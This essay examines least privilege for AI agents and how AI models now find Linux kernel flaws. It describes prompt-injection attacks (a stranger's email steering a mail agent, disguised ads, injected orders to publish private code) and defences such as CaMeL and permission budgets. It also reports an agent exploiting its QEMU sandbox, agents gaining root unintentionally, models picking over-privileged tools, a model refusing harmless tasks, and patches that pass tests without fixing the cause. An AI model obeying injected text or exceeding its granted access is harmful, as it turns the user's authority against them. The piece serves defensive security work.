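The developers who restricted tcpdump and OpenSSH could read the code to find out which privileges it needed. An agent has no fixed program to read, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. The agent gets a request in ordinary language and chooses its steps while it works.

In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on a bug report saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open one page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same report, the agent should lose its permission to write. Clearing the agent's memory before working out the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, the new permissions have to be worked out while that memory already contains untrusted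 text.

Untrusted text is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document and the agent follows them. A malicious file can take over gzip only if gzip has a bug, but prompt injection needs no such bug because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, since the agent uses its user's authority for the attacker's purposes.

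A runtime can't block every instruction the agent finds, because some of them are legitimate. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that sentence as part of the content if the user wanted a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to follow the document.

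Developers train models to distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones, but Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets an attacker get 1% through. This is the main reason to limit an agent's privileges with controls outside the model.

### Reading mail and booking a meeting

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find Bob's email about the budget and book a meeting with him at the time he suggests. Her inbox also contains an email from a stranger, with instructions to send her confidential mail to an outside address. If the model follows them, the damage depends on the agent's permissions:

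| Permissions | What the agent can use | What the stranger could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's full account | Her files, keys, command line, mail, calendar and logins | Theft or deletion of almost anything she can reach |
| A fixed list of tools | Every mail and calendar tool | Theft or deletion of her mail, and cancelled meetings, but no access to her diary |
| Permissions computed for the task | Reading mail, reading the calendar and creating an event | Confidential text in an invitation to an outside address |
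| Tracking of where data may flow | The steps of a plan made before the agent reads any mail | A wrong meeting time, if the plan reads the stranger's email at all |

A fixed list of tools has to cover everything Alice might ask for. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave a test email agent nine tools, including ones for sending and deleting, and a calendar agent seven. Alice could remove the sending tool, but she would have to put it back when she wanted the agent to answer Bob.

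Permissions computed for the task avoid this, but they leave a gap because the agent can send text in a meeting invitation. To book a meeting, it needs permission to read mail and create an invitation, and it needs only those two permissions to follow the stranger's instructions.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Developers of coding agents mostly rely on sandboxes and approval prompts. Anthropic has argued that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network, because an agent with free access to one can use it to get around the limits on the other. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes similar defaults, under which the agent has no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace.

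These limits suit an agent that works on code in one directory. They help less with Alice's meeting, since the agent has to read her private mail and contact someone else. Running it in a virtual machine would protect her other files, but the agent would still have any logins she gave it.

An agent may also gain privileges nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained root on one of the company's machines, according to SecurityWeek and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

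Approval prompts let an agent go beyond its sandbox when the user agrees. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. As with Windows administrator prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But an agent can ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and the user may not have seen the text that led it to ask. Parkinson and colleagues add that prompts rarely reflect what the agent can already access or how often it has asked.

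Tighter permissions mean more prompts unless somebody can predict what each task needs.

### Predicting permissions from the request

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small, separate model could make this prediction. The study used 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the model, a 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

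An agent got a permission only if its department was allowed that permission and the model predicted that the task needed it. To measure the risk, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions one, two or three points according to how dangerous it was, for a total of 31 points.

| Limit on permissions | Average points granted | Risk removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% | 0% |
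| Department only | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model only | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department and model | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

The model removes much more risk than a limit based on a person's department. But the figures for risk removed also count permissions the model wrongly withheld, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that few of the granted permissions were unnecessary. No setting met both conditions.

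Given six examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small model at the same thresholds.

The experiment didn't have agents carry out these tasks or test them against attacks, so it doesn't show how many attacks the method would stop or how many tasks would fail. A missing permission wouldn't always make a task fail, since some agents could ask the user for it and then finish. The method also relies on an honest request, because if an attacker can alter the task description, the model will grant whatever the altered task appears to need.

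Better predictions may not fix the remaining errors. A quarter of the unneeded grants involved a single permission for reading databases, which covered both harmless and confidential data. On Linux, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE is similarly broad because it applies to every file.

### A budget for extra access

Parkinson and colleagues proposed a different approach in October 2026, called elastic least privilege, which doesn't require a correct prediction at the start. The agent begins with a small set of permissions and leases more as it works, paying from a budget that refills over time. A separate service issues the permissions and keeps the budget, so the agent can't overspend. Extra access costs this much per minute:

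```
cost = s × sum of (h × w) over the extra permissions
s    = 1 / (1 − p)
```

Here w is the power of a permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The factor s depends on three things that are dangerous together: untrusted text, private data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. The variable p is the fraction of these already present in the session, so s is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two. The service refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

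It also records what a session has accessed, so an agent can't read private data, give up its read permission and then publish what it read.

In one worked example, an agent has to repair a program in a public repository. It has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to both read and write uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public place adds a second danger. An agent that reads first, asks to write only when it is ready and gives up both permissions when it finishes uses 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

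In a simulated attack, injected instructions told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent got access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget of 600 units ran out. The service refused both attempts to publish.

Parkinson and colleagues chose these settings to illustrate the idea, so the results are calculations, not measurements of tasks completed or attacks stopped. It is still unknown whether models would use less privilege if they could see its cost. Parkinson and colleagues cite another study, with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

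A budget limits how long an agent can hold private data, but copying a secret may take only seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. The ban on combining all three dangers would stop Alice's agent from inviting Bob to the meeting once it had read a stranger's email and her private mail, unless she approved an exception.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, can allow the invitation because it tracks what happens to each piece of data. It uses two models. A planning model sees Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never her mail. It writes a short program, which for her meeting might look like this:

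```
mail = search_mail(sender="Bob", about="budget")
time = ask_reader("What time does Bob suggest?", mail)
create_event("Budget meeting", time, guests=["Bob"])
```

The second model, called "ask_reader" here, reads the mail but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan one step at a time. The stranger's email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. But if the search returned the email, perhaps with a forged sender, it could mislead the second model about the time.

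Wrong data could do more harm if Alice had asked the agent to invite anyone Bob mentioned, because the stranger could then add a guest. CaMeL addresses this with tags, which it calls capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that they record where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which could forbid sending Alice's mail to a guest who isn't allowed to read it. Unlike an object capability, a tag doesn't give the program holding it access to anything.

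The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a collection of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks.

Later tests found a larger cost. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passed work to specialised ones. They tested five models with 949 attack cases for each model and arrangement, and measured harmless tasks separately:

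| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

The few attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. The coordinator copied text from a web page into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. A new version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text separately so the second planning model never sees it. This stopped every attack, but task completion fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

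Most failures happened because the agent couldn't change its plan. If a search result showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add one, but CaMeL could follow only the steps and alternatives already in its program. More capable models lost fewer tasks, presumably because they wrote better plans. Claude Fable 5's score is hard to interpret because the model often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL only reduced its score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

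GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL stopped no further attacks, and the model completed fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the test used a fixed set of attacks, and that participants in a large competition had found successful attacks against every leading model included. The reason to use CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 is therefore to protect against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain.

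Chang and colleagues generated new variants of 40 AgentDojo cases, and some variants produced successful attacks that the original cases had not.

CaMeL is harder to use when an agent works by viewing a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicked it while following the plan.

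### When harmless permissions combine

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that cannot read the payroll may be able to approve another agent's access to it. An agent may also write a file that a more powerful agent reads and acts on. A reviewer who checks each permission separately could miss both problems.

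Parisel's method looks for pairs of agents that could influence each other, either because one can write something the other reads or because they can communicate directly. It then measures how far across the organisation their permissions reach. For any two resources, the distance is

```
distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

where D is the depth, in the organisation's structure, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. With F at 1, two resources in different departments score 1/2, because only the whole company contains both. Two in different teams of the same department score 1/8. If the largest distance for a pair of agents reaches a threshold set by the company, the method links them. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through such links.

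The method is deliberately cautious, and a link doesn't prove that one agent can control another. It may therefore flag many harmless arrangements, but Parisel doesn't report how many. Parisel intends the method to supplement least privilege by showing which combinations need closer control.

One way to control AI agents' privileges is to forbid dangerous pairs of privileges. Noyan tested three such rules, with exceptions for departments whose work required the combination. One rule stopped most agents that could read databases from also sending web requests. The rules had no effect when the prediction model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair.

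If an attacker had bypassed the model, the rules would have removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk in three departments, but they would have blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. Noyan concluded that the system should wait until an agent has used one permission and then refuse the other. This should avoid most of the unnecessary refusals, but Noyan didn't test it.

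CaMeL's data policies are more precise because they let an agent have both permissions as long as private data doesn't reach the wrong person. But somebody has to write the policies, and neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used any in their tests. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on controlling what agents may do and listed limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.

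### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents. The report lists least privilege first among its ten principles. It recommends giving an agent only the access its current task needs, changing that access as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more.

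It divides the work among several parties:

- Agent developers should check each tool call before it runs and limit how often an agent can call tools.
- Organisations that use agents should decide which actions need fresh approval, and avoid giving agents excessive access to the machines they run on.
- Cloud companies should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

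The companion report calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, although it is not yet an enforceable rule. China's industry ministry has already told organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. The recommendations don't include an estimate of how many tasks would fail if everyone followed them, but experiments so far suggest that many could fail with weaker models.

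An agent's privileges also depend heavily on the people who install it, since a developer can't control what access they grant. The companion report cites Huawei Cloud's warning to OpenClaw users "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

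## Does AI make root cheaper to replace or cheaper to seize?

Limiting an AI agent or any other program to a few files does little good if the program can become root through a flaw in the kernel. During 2026, AI models made such flaws much cheaper to find. The same models can also do some of the work that made finer-grained control expensive, such as rewriting old code or proving it correct.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

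OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 4, 2026) describes an automated search for Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root. One run confirmed 948 such flaws and drafted a patch for each, for $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the model it used.

The stages below follow Leong's outline in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026). Most of the figures come from *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report by the Russian news site OpenNET.

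1. Scout agents picked out the code most likely to contain flaws, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read that code and flagged suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724.
4. Exploit agents tested what an attacker could do with each flaw on a system with the usual defences. They got root with 948 and leaked information with 291.
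5. Agents drafted patches, and people checked every exploit and patch.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 new ones. OpenAI wrote that the kernel's maintainers were moving quickly to patch the flaws.

The exploits worked on typical Linux distributions, but only 21 of the root exploits, or about 2% if OpenAI tried them all, worked on the hardened system used in Google's kernelCTF contest. That system exposes less of the kernel, so the result supports Huon's advice to let programs reach less of it. But a single run nearly matched the 26 root exploits that contestants had demonstrated there during 2026. One agent also found a flaw in QEMU, the software isolating its test machine, and a later stage built a working exploit for it.

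### From one flaw to 948

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan reported using OpenAI's o3 model to find one unknown flaw in the kernel's file-sharing code. He gave the model no tools or agent software.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, later used a short script that asked Claude to look for a flaw in each kernel source file in turn. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* reports five confirmed flaws, one dating from 2003, and several hundred crashes that he had not had time to check. Models released six to eight months earlier found only a small fraction of what he found with Opus 4.6. The Copy Fail bug turned up after a model had examined the kernel for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*.

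Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and that it had gained root on Linux without help. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash the system.

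OpenAI reported in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that it had 24 root exploits for Linux by June. The November run, less than five months later, produced 948. The figures come from different models and different amounts of searching, so the difference between them doesn't measure model improvement alone.

### Why attackers may gain

The work cost $1.2 million for 948 flaws, or about $1,280 for each working root exploit. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one. An attacker needs only one exploit that works on the target, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. Carlini and colleagues described Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

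Attackers may not have the best models at first, since Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. This head start helps defenders only if they can use it to repair machines, and repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers.

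A kernel maintainer quoted by InfoQ said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Later in the year, recorded flaws approached 2,000 per kernel release, and maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Most of these flaws probably matter little on most machines, as in Alsawaf's triage, but someone still has to fix them.

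In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, stopped reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. He said patches written with AI had gone from a weekly event to half of what he saw in review. His comments appear in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), which quotes reports by The Register. The same reports say that Microsoft fixed 974 flaws in September and Oracle 1,449 in a single month, far more fixes than most companies' staff can install promptly. Attackers increasingly aim at flaws AI has found. With Copy Fail, they had working code within a day of disclosure.

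AI can also write patches, but its patches are less reliable than its discoveries of flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws, including Copy Fail. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known attack route and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches succeeded. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without fixing the cause. The title of Bressers' interview with Hoodlet, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), gives a rough failure rate.

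The researchers chose hard cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information, so the figure of one half may be too pessimistic for routine bugs. The result is still a good reason to read such patches before installing them.

### Why defenders may gain

A kernel contains a finite number of flaws at any moment, and each good patch removes one for everybody who installs it. Patching shows early signs of having an effect. Torvalds wrote in November that, according to the lead developer of BPF, fixes in that part of the kernel were arriving faster than new reports. He thought most other parts had not reached that point, but wrote that "we _may_ be starting to see the tide starting to turn".

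The overlap between OpenAI's findings and flaws already under discussion gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remained undiscovered. If the run's 948 flaws were a random sample of those in the kernel, other people would already have found about a third of the total. Similar models probably find similar flaws, so the true share is likely lower. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more flaws, so the next model may find many in code that has no known flaws today.

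Developers have one lasting advantage because they can search new code for flaws before anyone else runs it. In June OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Developers had fixed three within days of introducing them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run for this reason. They point out that people once worried about fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing did help attackers, but it is now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is reasonable for software that developers update constantly, but much less reassuring for a router that nobody has updated since it was installed.

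### Rewriting, dividing and proving

Finding flaws faster doesn't reduce the power a program has. Somebody has to restructure the program or the system around it to do that, and this work has been slow and expensive for fifty years.

The simplest part to automate is translation from C into a memory-safe language such as Rust. In 2025, CRUST-Bench tested models on translating 100 C projects into safe Rust, and the best model succeeded with 15 of them on a single attempt. Results were better by February 2026, at least with an expert in charge. Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, reported that he had moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in about two weeks with Claude Code and Codex. The result was about 25,000 lines, and he thought the job would have taken him several months by hand.

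Kling could check the translation by requiring the old and new versions to produce identical output. Most old programs have no comparable tests. Translation also has limits inside an operating system, because code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses. Mythos Preview found a flaw in such code in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A malicious customer could use the flaw to write outside the permitted memory on the host, although the model did not manage to turn this into a full break-out.

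There is much less evidence about dividing programs into compartments. KubeCap used a language model to help remove unneeded Linux capabilities, but it left each program in one piece. A model can compare a translated program with the original because the two should do the same thing. But an undivided program doesn't specify what, for example, its image decoder should be unable to reach, and no test fails when a boundary is too loose. Models could probably help with the mechanical part, such as passing settings between the new processes, where the developers of the sandboxed gzip made a mistake.

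The best results so far are proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with a company called Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. They converted existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements, which Claude proved about the compiled code. The proofs cover 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that the program ends normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

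Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof had 27 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are considerably longer for the same amount of code. Their length matters less than it would have in 2009, because nobody has to write them by hand. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

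Nearly all of this is library code that takes an input and returns a result. A kernel also has to manage many processors and devices at once, which is harder to describe mathematically. seL4's proofs cover only one processor core.

### What a fix and a proof cost

The next table compares the cost of fixing one flaw with the cost of a proof that rules out a class of flaws. It assumes that a skilled engineer costs $1,000 a day or $200,000 a year, that reviewing a draft patch takes a day, and that half the patches fail and each take two more days to fix.

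| Purchase | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One root flaw found, with a draft patch | $1.21 million ÷ 948 | $1,280 |
| The same flaw, properly fixed | $1,280 + $1,000 + half of $2,000 | $3,280 |
| Proof of seL4's 7,500 lines by hand | 11 person-years × $200,000 | $2.2 million |
| AI proof of one program with 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines × 10 tokens × 10 attempts × $25 per million tokens | $1,500 |

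Companies charge for model use by the token, which is a fragment of text. The last row is based on a guess about token use, not a reported cost, and it leaves out the cost of the people who prepare and check the statements. If Claude needed a thousand attempts instead of ten for each line it kept, the cost would be $150,000.

OpenAI found one root flaw for every 2,950 lines of code it searched. At that rate, 7,500 lines, the amount the seL4 proof covered, would contain two or three flaws, and fixing them would cost about $8,300. The seL4 proof cost about 260 times as much. Proving all 2.8 million lines at the seL4 rate would cost over $800 million even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, and Heiser thinks it grows faster.

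With AI, the gap may be small or gone. If a line of C becomes five instructions, the program in the last row has 3,600 lines. Fixing the flaws in that much code would cost about $4,000 if flaws were as common there as in the part of the kernel OpenAI searched. The proof could cost less than that or nearly 40 times as much, depending on how many attempts it takes.

A fix removes one known flaw but leaves an unknown number of others, so the buyer has to pay for more fixes as stronger models find them. A proof also covers flaws that nobody has found yet, but only those of the kind it was written to exclude. Copy Fail was a logic error, and a program can follow faulty logic without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

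When the code changes, at least part of the proof has to be redone. Neither proving a program correct nor recompiling it for CHERI takes away any of its privileges. The passwd program would still run as root after being recompiled for CHERI, or if Claude had proved that it could never crash.

### Trusting code that a model wrote

Using AI to replace programs that run as root means giving root to code that a model wrote. The model may have made mistakes that no person would think to look for, and someone may have tampered with the model or the text it was reading.

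Machine-checked proofs address part of this objection. A separate program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a model, a student or an attacker wrote the proof. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler either, whereas the proofs for AWS's Nitro hypervisor depend on the compiler being correct.

People still have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. A mistake in turning a fuzz test into mathematics would produce a valid proof of the wrong thing. The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use, so they don't apply directly to the version of a library on an ordinary Intel machine. A program with a hidden back door can still be proved not to crash. The zlib proof leaves much less room for a back door because a public standard defines what the code should produce. Most programs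 that run as root have no such standard, so somebody would have to write a precise description of what each may do, and other people would have to read it.

Independent review can catch some problems that the proofs don't cover. OpenAI had people check all its patches, and in the June project security engineers reviewed every finding because the models produced so many false alarms. At one patch a day, one engineer would need more than four years to review 948 patches. A second model could do a first review much faster, but it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if the same company trained both. Carlini and colleagues found that human experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. This suggests that models can help decide what to review first, but it is weaker evidence that they can approve a patch, which requires knowing what the program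 was supposed to do.

Separating a program's privileged code from the rest would make both AI rewriting and proofs of correctness more useful. If a model made a mistake while rewriting the unprivileged part of OpenSSH, the mistake would not by itself give an attacker root. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on the small privileged monitor, which is also the part most worth proving correct.
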